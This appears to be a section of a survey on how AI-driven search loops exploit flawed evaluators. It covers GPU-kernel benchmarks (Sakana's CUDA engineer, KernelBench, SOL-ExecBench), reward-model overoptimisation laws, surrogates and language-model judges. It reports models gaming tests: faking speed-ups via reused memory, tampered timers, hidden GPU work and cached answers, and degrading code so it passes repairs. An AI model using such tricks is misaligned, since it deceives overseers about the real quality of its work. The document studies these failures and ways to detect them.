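New test data can't expose an exploit if they have the same flaw as the old data. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026) compared several systems that search for the equation behind a set of measurements. In one population-growth problem, the stored times contained small rounding errors. A system called SR-Scientist returned the correct equation plus a tiny correction for these errors. On test data outside the training range, the corrected equation's error was about one eightieth of the exact equation's. The test therefore ranked the corrected equation higher, although the correction did no practical harm.

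### Trivial optima

Sometimes the evaluator applies its rule correctly in every case, but a useless solution gets the best score. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search sometimes moved towards stable, trivial solutions, and that a carefully designed verifier was needed to avoid them.

For example, suppose the aim is to find a large set of points with no three on a line, and the score is the percentage of triples that do not lie on a line. Any triangle scores 100%. Adding a fourth point can lower the score but can't raise it, so the score doesn't reward larger sets. The triangle is a degenerate solution like GenProg's empty list, and more accurate checking would not prevent it, because the triangle satisfies the rule.

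Yu and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. They ran Meta-Harness, which repeatedly rewrites a scaffold, on tasks that require a complete web application, with security as the only feedback. On the search tasks, the share of applications that withstood the attacks rose from 50.0% to 67.9%, while the share that worked correctly fell from 60.7% to 50.0%. The share that did both rose only from 42.9% to 46.4%. They note that a scaffold can improve security by rejecting behaviour that the program needs.

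A trivial solution can expose a missing check in the evaluator. For a KV-cache rule, the trivial optimum is to keep every token, because the model usually answers best when it can see the whole text. The memory limit was supposed to exclude this solution, but the evaluator did not check whether rules stayed within the budget. In other cases, the missing condition can be harder to identify. A mathematician may recognise a construction as trivial only after seeing it, and then has to find a condition that excludes it without excluding interesting ones.

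### How often loops find exploits

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* covers more AlphaEvolve use than any of the individual cases above. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Google DeepMind researchers interviewed the mathematicians, followed their discussions with the AlphaEvolve team and logged every experiment. According to the researchers, exploits were a frequent failure, even though an automated reviewer looked for known weaknesses before each experiment. One participant said that runs that seemed to be going well were often "cheating", and another described how much work it took to close the loopholes.

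The study does not report how many of its 2,300 experiments produced an exploit, so the exploit rate is unknown. Participants often started a short trial, watched its progress and restarted it with different settings. They might have restarted because of an exploit, because the score gave too little guidance, or because they had changed their minds about the problem. They could also have missed exploits. Programs were often more than a thousand lines long, so participants mostly judged them by their score charts, their constructions and pictures of the results.

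Exploits did not stop the mathematicians from making progress. They found new solutions to several problems and published papers about them.

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, audited 90 runs and found no case in which a candidate or agent had gained access to the evaluator or its hidden test cases. Their system, AgenticEvolve, lets a language-model agent write and run its own experiments before submitting a program to the evaluator. They compared it with a version that could not run experiments and with OpenEvolve, running each system five times on each of two tasks with each of three inexpensive models. The tasks were to pack items into as few bins as possible as they arrive and to schedule jobs in a workshop.

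When a program failed during the runs, the feedback to the model included the program's printed output and error messages, so a candidate could in principle have used them to leak hidden data. The system also relied on its own access rules, without isolation by the operating system. The researchers later closed the feedback channel.

AgenticEvolve's results also held up on new data. On a standard set of bin-packing problems that none of the searches had used, its programs needed on average 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on the model, while the rule FunSearch had found needed 5.3% more. In the scheduling task, average delays were 82% to 85% of the reference rule's on the hidden cases and 84% to 86% on new ones. A small difference like this is expected when a search picks the best of many candidates.

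In one run, the agent used its experiments to generate 400 packing sequences from the published description of the task and measure where the standard rule wasted space. It designed a better rule from these measurements, which also beat the standard rule on the hidden cases. A model's ability to investigate a problem can therefore lead to real solutions as well as exploits.

The audit covered only one kind of exploit. Good results on new instances make memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out a flaw in the scheduling simulator, which would have affected old and new instances alike. The researchers found no cases of the access they looked for in 90 runs, but that is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% per run.

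Search pressure was also low. The runs evaluated 90 to 180 new candidates each, at most about 10,800 in total, whereas a single AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs. If one program in 10,000 is an exploit, as in the previous section's example, there is a 34% chance that none would appear in any of these 90 runs, but an 86% chance that at least one would appear in a single run of 20,000 programs. Exploits can therefore be rare among programs but common among long runs, so the audit is consistent with the mathematicians' experience.

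The individual cases are less useful for estimating how often searches exploit loopholes. In one KV-cache experiment, two of four searches exploited the missing length check, but they shared an evaluator, a starting program and a language model, so this is closer to one observation than to two. The published cases are also a selected sample, like the anecdotes from evolutionary computation. The same is true of published cases from loops that write GPU code, where a candidate can also exploit the way running time is measured.

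These reports include only the exploits that someone noticed. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because they knew the model's score with its full cache, and no rule that discards most of the cache should score so close to it. In an open mathematical problem, nobody knows the best possible score, so an exploit that slightly beats the published record would look like a real improvement.

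## GPU speed-ups that came from the test harness

Hardware limits how fast a program can run, so some exploits are easier to catch in searches for faster programs than in open mathematical problems. One example is the search for faster GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip as thousands of copies that process different parts of the data at once. Neural networks do nearly all their arithmetic in kernels, so faster kernels make models cheaper to train and run.

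An evaluation harness usually scores a kernel in three steps.

1. It runs the kernel and a trusted reference program on the same inputs and checks that their outputs match within a small tolerance.
2. It runs both programs several more times and measures how long they take.
3. It divides the reference's time by the kernel's time. A kernel that takes half as long has a speed-up of 2×.

Each step can go wrong. The test inputs may be so alike that a wrong kernel still gives the right outputs. A kernel may do its work where the timer doesn't record it, or do the work once and reuse the result. The reference may also be needlessly slow, which inflates every kernel's measured speed-up.

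### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task is to write a kernel that does the same thing as a given operation in PyTorch, a neural-network library, but runs faster.

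The system first had language models translate the PyTorch code into a working kernel, then improved that kernel in an evolutionary loop. The prompts included up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, with measurements of how they used the hardware. A mix of models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated four new kernels at a time. The system also archived successful kernels as examples for other tasks, so an exploit found on one task could appear in prompts for others.

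Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on those tasks. Sakana AI's project page, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), listed a few far larger claims, including 381× for instance normalisation, which rescales data, and 147× for multiplying lower triangular matrices.

Users on X soon tested the kernels. One reported that a kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150× was about three times slower. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a repost of a news report from that week, mentions the slowdown and quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who blamed a subtle error in the code.

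Sakana posted a correction on 22 February, two days after the date on its paper. According to the copy in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked a user called main_horse for testing its kernels and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The technology site Hackster added the statement on 24 February to its original story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

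The quoted statement doesn't explain the memory exploit, but KernelBench's harness had a flaw that fits the description. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains that the harness ran the reference before the candidate. The candidate's output could then be placed in memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that filled in one row in a hundred would do about 1% of the work, and the other rows would already be correct. Running the candidate first removes this flaw.

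Sakana's researchers later ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× when the researchers excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50× to 120×. The lower average is an estimate for the remaining tasks only, and the excluded tasks may also have had some genuine gains.

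The roughly 30,000 kernels that Sakana released in 2025 still need screening. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used them in a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers started with the fastest kernel marked correct and worked down the list, rejecting any that gamed the task or only called PyTorch.

### KernelBench's exploits and repairs

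KernelBench's developers have since revised it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four recurring patterns:

- The submitted code contains no kernel and calls PyTorch or an Nvidia library instead.
- The code contains a kernel but never runs it, and uses a simpler or existing program instead.
- The kernel does nothing, and the harness reads the reference's answer from reused memory.
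- The harness starts or stops the clock at the wrong point, or times one queue of GPU work while the kernel runs in another.

Code that calls an existing library breaks the rules of the task, but it can still be correct and as fast as measured, whereas the measured speed of an empty or mistimed kernel is false.

Dozens of the tasks also finished within microseconds on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel hid the difference between fast and slow code. The developers enlarged the data until the simpler tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. For example, the time for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

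Other tasks had trivial answers. In one, the chain of operations always produced 1s, so a kernel could return 1s without computing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had removed 43 tasks for this and similar faults. The developers repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced those they couldn't fix. They also added a tool that draws test inputs from several distributions, though users have to switch it on. They warn that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear after each repair, and they advise people to inspect any high-scoring kernel.

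### How many speed-ups survive a stricter harness

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for five kernels per task, kept the fastest correct one, and then made the evaluation stricter. It checked each kernel on three more versions of the inputs: three times as large, a hundredth as large, and with the signs reversed. It also turned on TF32 in the PyTorch reference, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia GPUs at a small loss of precision. The average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch.

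The extra inputs exposed an exploit behind the largest speed-up in the benchmark, a 374× score for a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5. The original test inputs contain no negative numbers, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The kernel therefore returned any input with the same dimensions as the test data without processing it. The model could work out the dimensions and the range of values because the prompt included the code that generates the test inputs. Reversing the signs of the inputs revealed the exploit, but testing new sizes would not have, because the program used a proper ReLU kernel for inputs of any other size.

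Most of the overall drop came from the faster reference. On chains of several operations, enabling TF32 in the PyTorch reference cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the extra inputs then lowered it to 0.85×. On single operations, the extra inputs mattered more, cutting the average from 1.37× to 1.17× before any change to the reference. A kernel that beats PyTorch only because TF32 is off is faster than PyTorch with that setting, but it has little value because users can get the same gain by turning TF32 on.

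The researchers then audited the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under both changes. Two language models reviewed the code and agreed on six suspects. A manual check confirmed that four of the six, or 0.9% of the 453, were exploits. More of the 453 are probably wrong, since eight kernels that only one model flagged contained invalid mathematical shortcuts whose outputs happened to fall within the tolerance.

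In one of the four confirmed cases, a kernel by Kimi K2.6 passed every test with a speed-up of 8.3×, even though it was wrong. The task was to multiply each of about a billion numbers in a grid by a target value for its column, apply a simple function, and average the results. The kernel used the target for the row instead. Both the numbers and the targets were random, so this barely changed the average.

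In *SOL-ExecBench*, Nvidia researchers Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) counted exploits during a search by teams of language-model agents on 235 tasks taken from current AI models. In each round, the agents could build on valid kernels from earlier rounds. The harness and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 of roughly 4,000 submissions, or 14.5%.

| Exploit | How it works | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
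| Lower precision | Computes with 16-bit numbers and converts the result to 32 bits | 259 |
| Altered timer | Replaces the functions that measure running time | 134 |
| Hidden work | Computes in a GPU queue that the timer doesn't record | 100 |
| Stored answers | Saves the correct output during the check and returns it during timing | 67 |
| Other | Includes background threads and skipping the work after one correct run | 29 |

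The total depends on what the rules count as an exploit. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the output stays within tight tolerances, because some tasks don't need 32 bits. Without that category, the rejection rate would be about 8%. The total also includes only exploits that the checks detected.

Some of these exploits could arise from an ordinary programming mistake. In one case, a program recorded its GPU operations so that the harness could replay them quickly. The kernel ran correctly during the recording but was not captured, because it ran on a different queue. The replays therefore did no work and finished almost instantly, while the correct output from the first run was still in memory.

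*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that reported speed-ups of more than 1,000× on a component of large language models. The test harness reused the same inputs in every timed run, so a kernel could compute the answer once and then return the saved copy. In response, the researchers added rules against such exploits to every agent's first prompt.

A kernel can also pass a fair test and still be of little use in a complete model. *FastKernels* (2026) found that speed-ups of up to 6.6× on individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25× when the whole model ran. Some of this drop is expected. If a kernel accounts for a quarter of a model's running time, making it 6.6 times faster speeds up the model by only about 1.27×. But only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the model without changes, so the kernel-level tests had also missed faults.

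These comparisons show how much credit kernels wrongly receive under a weak harness, but they show less clearly how much the harness limits the search. Zhang and colleagues rescored existing kernels, and Sakana's researchers removed tasks, so neither result shows whether a search with a sound harness from the start would have found better kernels.

### Repairs that give up the speed

A harness that checks only correctness has the opposite weakness, because it can accept slow code. In *CUDA Beaver*, Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 213 broken kernels, with their error messages and up to five attempts to repair each one. The models sometimes replaced the optimised code with a simpler, slower program that passed the tests, which the researchers call "repair by degeneration". This resembles the way GenProg fixed bugs by deleting the features that contained them.

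GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the kernels when there was no speed requirement, but only 15.5% when a repair also had to run at 1.5 times the speed of a reference program. This drop of 40 percentage points was the largest among the seven models. MiniMax-M2.7 had the smallest drop, 8.5 points, but it had repaired only 13.5% of the kernels without the speed requirement.

A faithful repair may also fail to beat a strong reference by 50%, so this drop doesn't prove degeneration. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at repairs that succeeded only after the first attempt. About a third of these were slower than the reference, though the share ranged from 9.1% to 56.2% across models. This figure still measures only speed, and some of the slow repairs may have kept the original design.

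A loop that selects for speed would usually not select such repairs. They become a problem when a loop uses the tests only to check whether broken code now works.

### Checking a timing against the hardware

A kernel has to move data and do arithmetic, and the chip can do each only at a certain rate. Its running time therefore can't be lower than

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

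Take a kernel that reads a 4,096 by 4,096 array of 32-bit numbers, changes each number, and writes the result. The array has 16.8 million numbers of four bytes each, or 67 MB. Reading and writing it moves 134 MB. An H100's main memory can transfer 3.35 TB per second, so the kernel needs at least

134 MB / 3.35 TB per second ≈ 40 microseconds.

If the harness reports 5 microseconds, there is an error in the measurement, or the kernel skipped some of the work. (Part of the array may also remain in the chip's fast cache from an earlier run, so Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run.)

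Arithmetic limits how fast a GPU can multiply large matrices. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. Moving the data takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds, so any measured time below that is suspect.

The same calculation would have caught the 374× ReLU kernel. Its test array holds about 1.6 billion numbers, and Zhang and colleagues used an H200, whose memory transfers 4.8 TB per second. Reading and writing the array takes at least 2.7 milliseconds, so a real 374× speed-up would mean that PyTorch took at least a second.

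Smaller exploits are harder to catch because most kernels take much longer than the minimum time. If skipping part of the work shortens the running time in proportion, the bound in the 40-microsecond example would miss the following exploits.

| Time for the full computation | Share of the work a kernel could skip without going below 40 microseconds |
|---|---|
| 45 microseconds | 11% |
| 50 microseconds | 20% |
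| 80 microseconds | 50% |
| 400 microseconds | 90% |

Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times faster than its PyTorch reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. Across their tasks, a kernel's speed-up was almost unrelated to its distance from that limit (correlation 0.10). Computing in lower precision, the most common exploit in their data, can also save time without bringing a kernel near the limit.

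A time below the calculated minimum isn't proof of an exploit either. The tool that Lin and colleagues use calculates the minimum from the size of the data and ignores the values, so a legitimate shortcut can take less time than the minimum. For example, three KernelBench tasks produce zeros whatever the input. GPT-5.5 correctly returned zeros on all three, with speed-ups of 34× to 235×. Zhang and colleagues excluded these tasks because the tasks were at fault, not the kernels. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the minimum as a reason to check both the kernel and the calculation.

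### Speed-ups that held up

GPT-5.5, the model behind the ReLU exploit, also wrote a genuine kernel that ran 8.5 times faster than PyTorch. The task was GELU, another operation that changes each number in an array separately. PyTorch's version launched seven kernels in a row, each of which read the whole array from main memory and wrote it back. The new kernel read each number once and did all seven steps on it. This cuts memory traffic about sevenfold, so a speed-up of this size is physically plausible. The kernel also used about half as much memory and gave correct outputs on all four versions of the inputs.

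GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of all tasks under the stricter evaluation, even though its average speed-up was below 1×. Its results were better when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the GPU's fast matrix hardware by default. On chains of operations, GPT-5.5's correct kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Matrix multiplication takes less time in this format, so combining the remaining steps saves a larger share of the total time.

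Lin and colleagues also report real progress after removing the exploits. Their agents cut the median distance from the hardware limit by a factor of 2.0 to 3.4, depending on the type of task. But the starting programs were easy to beat because their writers had aimed for readable code rather than speed.

Sakana's system still produced gains after its researchers built a stricter benchmark with several input settings per task. Lange and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.5× for the operations a network performs when it is used, and smaller ones for the operations needed to train it. Some kernels lost their advantage on input sizes the search had not tried, but those for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, remained faster.

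## Reward models, surrogates and language-model judges as evaluators

An evaluator can score a GPU kernel by running it and timing it. Many goals have no such direct test, or the test is too slow to repeat thousands of times. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication result takes less than a millisecond, but testing how long a battery lasts under fast charging takes about four days, and one detailed network simulation takes 11 to 27 hours. In such cases a loop can use a model as its evaluator. A *reward model* learns from examples to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A *surrogate* learns to predict the result of a slow measurement. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that scores candidates by following written instructions.

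### Why search finds a trained scorer's mistakes

A unit test applies the same explicit check to every program, however unusual. A reward model or surrogate generalises from examples, so it tends to be accurate on candidates that resemble them, but nothing in its training limits how wrong it can be on others.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. Suppose that longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, and that every answer in the training data has fewer than 200 words. A reward model fitted to these data may score answers only by their length. It will correctly rank new answers whose lengths are similar to those in the training data, so a check on held-out data of the same kind will reveal no fault. But a search for the highest score will return the longest answer the generator can write.

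A scorer overrates some candidates far from its training data and underrates others. The search keeps the overrated ones and discards the underrated ones, so the errors among its winners are mostly overestimates. Rescoring the winners with the same scorer doesn't remove these errors, though it would average out random ones. An evolutionary loop builds on the overrated winners, so it moves further from the training data with each round.

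### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect for reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-n sampling, in which they drew *n* answers to each prompt from a language model and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest, and they recorded that answer's gold score.

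They describe the amount of selection by how far it moves the output away from the generator's ordinary answers. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of samples, and its square root is the distance

*d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

The gold score then closely followed

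true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. An average answer has a true reward of 0, and one unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. Each further step in *d* adds *a* − 2*bd*, so true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where it equals *a*²/4*b*, and falls after that.

The table shows the curve for *a* = 1 and two values of *b*, chosen for illustration.

| Samples *n* | Distance *d* | True reward, *b* = 0.25 | True reward, *b* = 0.125 |
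|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| 24,000,000 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With *b* at 0.25, the best number of samples is about 150. Drawing 10,000, or 67 times as many, gives a worse answer, and at 24 million the selected answer is no better than an average one. The proxy score doesn't show this decline, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*. Halving *b* doubles the height of the peak but moves it from 150 samples to 24 million. A loop that stayed at 150 samples after this improvement would get only half of the benefit.

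Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the curve up to 60,000 before seeing those results. Both *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and *b* was smaller for larger models. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

In this experiment, the useful amount of selection depended on the evaluator and hardly at all on the size of the generator, though Gao and colleagues tried only two generator sizes. The generator with 6 billion parameters gave better answers from the start than the one with 1.2 billion, and its answers improved less with selection. But true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same.

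Gao and colleagues interpret *a* as reflecting ordinary random error, which reduces the gain from selection but can't reverse it if the errors follow a bell curve. They attribute most of *b* to answers unlike those in the training data. They did not measure the two kinds of error separately, so this remains an interpretation. The rare, very large errors that Kwa and colleagues studied could also make true reward fall. If those errors are independent of quality, true reward would fall only back to the average, whereas Gao's formula predicts that it eventually falls below the average.

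The "true" reward in these experiments came from a model. The gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share mistakes. If both overrate the same confident but wrong answer, that answer counts as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between reward models could keep the results from applying in real settings, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

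The best-of-n formula doesn't apply directly to an evolutionary loop either. Best-of-n stays close to the generator because *d* grows very slowly with the number of samples. In reinforcement learning, where each update starts from the last one, Gao and colleagues found that *d* grew much faster and the true reward followed a different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). They conclude that distance can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. In an evolutionary loop, the number of candidates alone may also understate how far the search has moved from the scorer's training data.

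### Choosing how many samples to draw

Finding the best *n* with this formula requires knowing *a* and *b*. Later work looks for ways to choose *n* from the amount of training data or a small set of true scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of training data can support. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* answers and provides no information about any others. If a share *p* of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the selector can at best find the top one among roughly 2*pM* answers. The average gain over an ordinary answer is therefore at most

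σ√(2 × min{*d*², ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

More selection raises this limit only until *d*² reaches ln(1 + 2*pM*). If 1% of answers are relevant, the limit stops rising at about 56 samples with 1,000 comparisons and at about 5,400 samples with 100,000. Beyond these points, further selection can't help in the model. True reward may peak earlier, and the limit doesn't show how fast reward falls after the peak.

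To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each reward model. For the smallest reward models, the predicted curve, based on √(log *M*), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. But a curve based on log *M* fit almost equally well, explaining 99.0%. The predicted curve had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models.

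Either form implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. But the experiment tests the height of the peak, not Gao's formula for the rise and fall around it. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones.

The main theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is that the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

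The theorem as stated, for any bounded true reward, is too broad. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score have a true reward of 1, those in the top 0.1% have a true reward of 2, and all others have 0. The average true reward is then 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.10 with 30 and 1.26 with 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The result holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as it would with a scorer that is reliable up to some level and misleading above it.

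If there is only one peak, Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, can find it for best-of-n using a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true scores.

1. It converts each proxy score to a percentile *u* between 0 and 1.
2. For any *n*, it weights the true scores in proportion to *u*^(*n* − 1), which is how the percentile of the best of *n* samples is distributed. This gives an estimate of the average true reward at that *n*.
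3. It solves for the *n* at which this estimate stops rising.

The same approach can tune a softer rule that picks one of the *n* answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In one test, the researchers deliberately made the proxy score wrong for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft rule gave a true reward about 10% higher than always picking the top-scoring answer. The researchers also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found a setting near the peak.

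HedgeTune still needs a true evaluator to score answers in the region where the proxy is most likely to fail. The best of 10,000 samples is on average at the 99.99th percentile. A calibration set of 1,000 random answers has about a 90% chance of containing none above that level, so it would provide little evidence about the effect of such a large search.

Theoretical work has also examined changes to the selection rule. According to Khalaf and colleagues, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from over-optimisation when *n* is large. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate in pairwise comparisons instead of average true reward. They find that best-of-n is still vulnerable to over-optimisation by this measure, and they propose a variant that they prove is not.

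### A protein that scored higher as it grew dimmer

The experiments by Gao, Aouad, Khalaf and their colleagues all use a reward model as the truth. Liu and colleagues instead searched for variants of green fluorescent protein and compared the results with published physical measurements of how brightly its variants glow.

A surrogate trained on sequences close to the natural protein guided a search over a wider range of sequences and was not updated during the search. As the selected variants moved away from the training data, the surrogate's score rose to about 5.6, while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

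This is direct evidence that search can drive a surrogate's score and the real measurement in opposite directions. But it is only a brief demonstration, which Liu and colleagues use to motivate a system that keeps updating its surrogates. They don't say what kind of surrogate they used, how long the search ran or what units the scores are in, so it is hard to judge how serious the drop was or how much search it took. They also don't report repeated runs.

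Testing the final candidate would catch such a failure, but a poor surrogate can still waste the budget for real tests. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical surrogate, to choose which programs to test in full simulations of five engineering problems. On four of them, the search did worse than one with the same number of simulations and no surrogate. They suggest that the surrogate failed because it relied on how similar the programs' code was, and similar code can perform very differently.

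### A judge that disagreed with itself

Language-model judges can assess qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a mathematical construction is simple or gives insight. Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used such a judge with OpenEvolve in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*. They were looking for bijections, rules that pair each object in one set with exactly one object in another. The objects were Dyck paths, which are staircase-like paths that never cross a diagonal, and related structures.

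Each program's score had two parts. For a small problem size, the harness listed all the objects and measured how many of the program's outputs belonged to the target set, how many were distinct, and how much of the target set they covered. A language model then judged whether the program was simple, whether it did what its description said, and whether it was "cheating". The cheating check was necessary because some programs simply listed both sets and paired their items in order, which is valid but explains nothing.

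When the researchers had the same model score the same program several times, the scores covered the entire possible range. They don't say how many times they repeated this or how often the extreme scores occurred, so the size of the typical error is unknown. But the inconsistency made it hard to decide how much weight to give the judge. Useless programs kept high scores when the judge had too little weight, and lucky scores misdirected the search when it had too much.

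Averaging repeated scores would reduce this noise, but the judge also made systematic mistakes. One problem defined a property called bounce slightly differently from usual, and the judge's early feedback focused on changing the definition back to the usual one. Later, a program got a near-perfect score by searching through paths until it found one with the required bounce. A mathematician would have rejected it at once because it didn't give a rule that explained the connection.

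The researchers could measure success without the judge, since a complete list of objects of a given size shows whether a program is a bijection at that size. By this test, OpenEvolve rediscovered one known bijection after 60 iterations. It failed to find a second known bijection, which GPT-5 had produced when asked directly, and did not solve an open problem. The noisy judge may have contributed to these failures, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. The exact part of the score was also uninformative, because many different programs got the same value. In addition, the generator kept returning to famous results that didn't apply.

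Brown, He and colleagues recommend using language models to filter programs, for example by removing those that cheat, rather than to score them. A filter adds no noise to the ranking of the programs that pass, though a large search could still find programs that it wrongly passes.

### Gains measured by the judge that guided the search

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, they claim that evolution can make stable progress with language-model judges as its only evaluators. Their system, MADE, breaks a request into specific requirements, such as "the chart is a scatter plot". The judge answers yes or no to each one, and the candidate's score is the share of yes answers. The judge also explains what is wrong, and the generator uses this feedback to revise the candidate.

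The tests of MADE used four benchmarks, with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the usual generator and a stronger one, GPT-4o, as the judge. The table compares MADE's final results with a single direct answer or, for DevAI, with the best of its first candidates.

| Benchmark and measure | Before evolution | After evolution | Who scored the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGen, reasoning and language tasks, average out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge |
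| MatPlotBench, charts, average out of 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 | The judge |
| InfoBench, hard instructions, all constraints met | 72% | 95% | Not stated |
| DevAI, software requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | Not stated |
| DevAI, whole tasks solved | 3.6% | 1.8% | Not stated |

The BigGen and MatPlotBench results depend on the judge, GPT-4o. The loop produced answers that GPT-4o scored higher, but those answers may have been better, closer to GPT-4o's preferences, or both. The gain from written feedback has the same problem. Removing the feedback lowered the MatPlotBench score from 59.9 to 54.3, but a judge's feedback would be expected to raise a generator's scores from that judge even if some of the advice was wrong.

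InfoBench and DevAI might provide better evidence if someone else scored them, but Zhao and colleagues don't say who did. On DevAI, the share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points while the share of tasks solved halved. The solve rates correspond to a fall from two tasks to one out of 55, which could easily be chance. Even so, meeting more requirements did not lead to more solved tasks. The headline comparison also overstates what evolution added. MADE's 61.9% was 22 points above the best competing system, but its first candidates were already almost nine points ahead.

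Zhao and colleagues did test whether the judge was consistent. They had it score charts repeatedly at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and also after adding noise to the images. Agreement between individual scores was high, at 0.895 and 0.933, where 1 is perfect. This is evidence against the kind of instability in the bijection study, at least for charts. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, one that always scores longer answers higher would reward padding.

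The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Checking whether a chart has a title is much easier than judging whether a bijection gives insight, so breaking a task into concrete requirements may well reduce noise, but it will still miss any quality the requirements leave out. The studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked.

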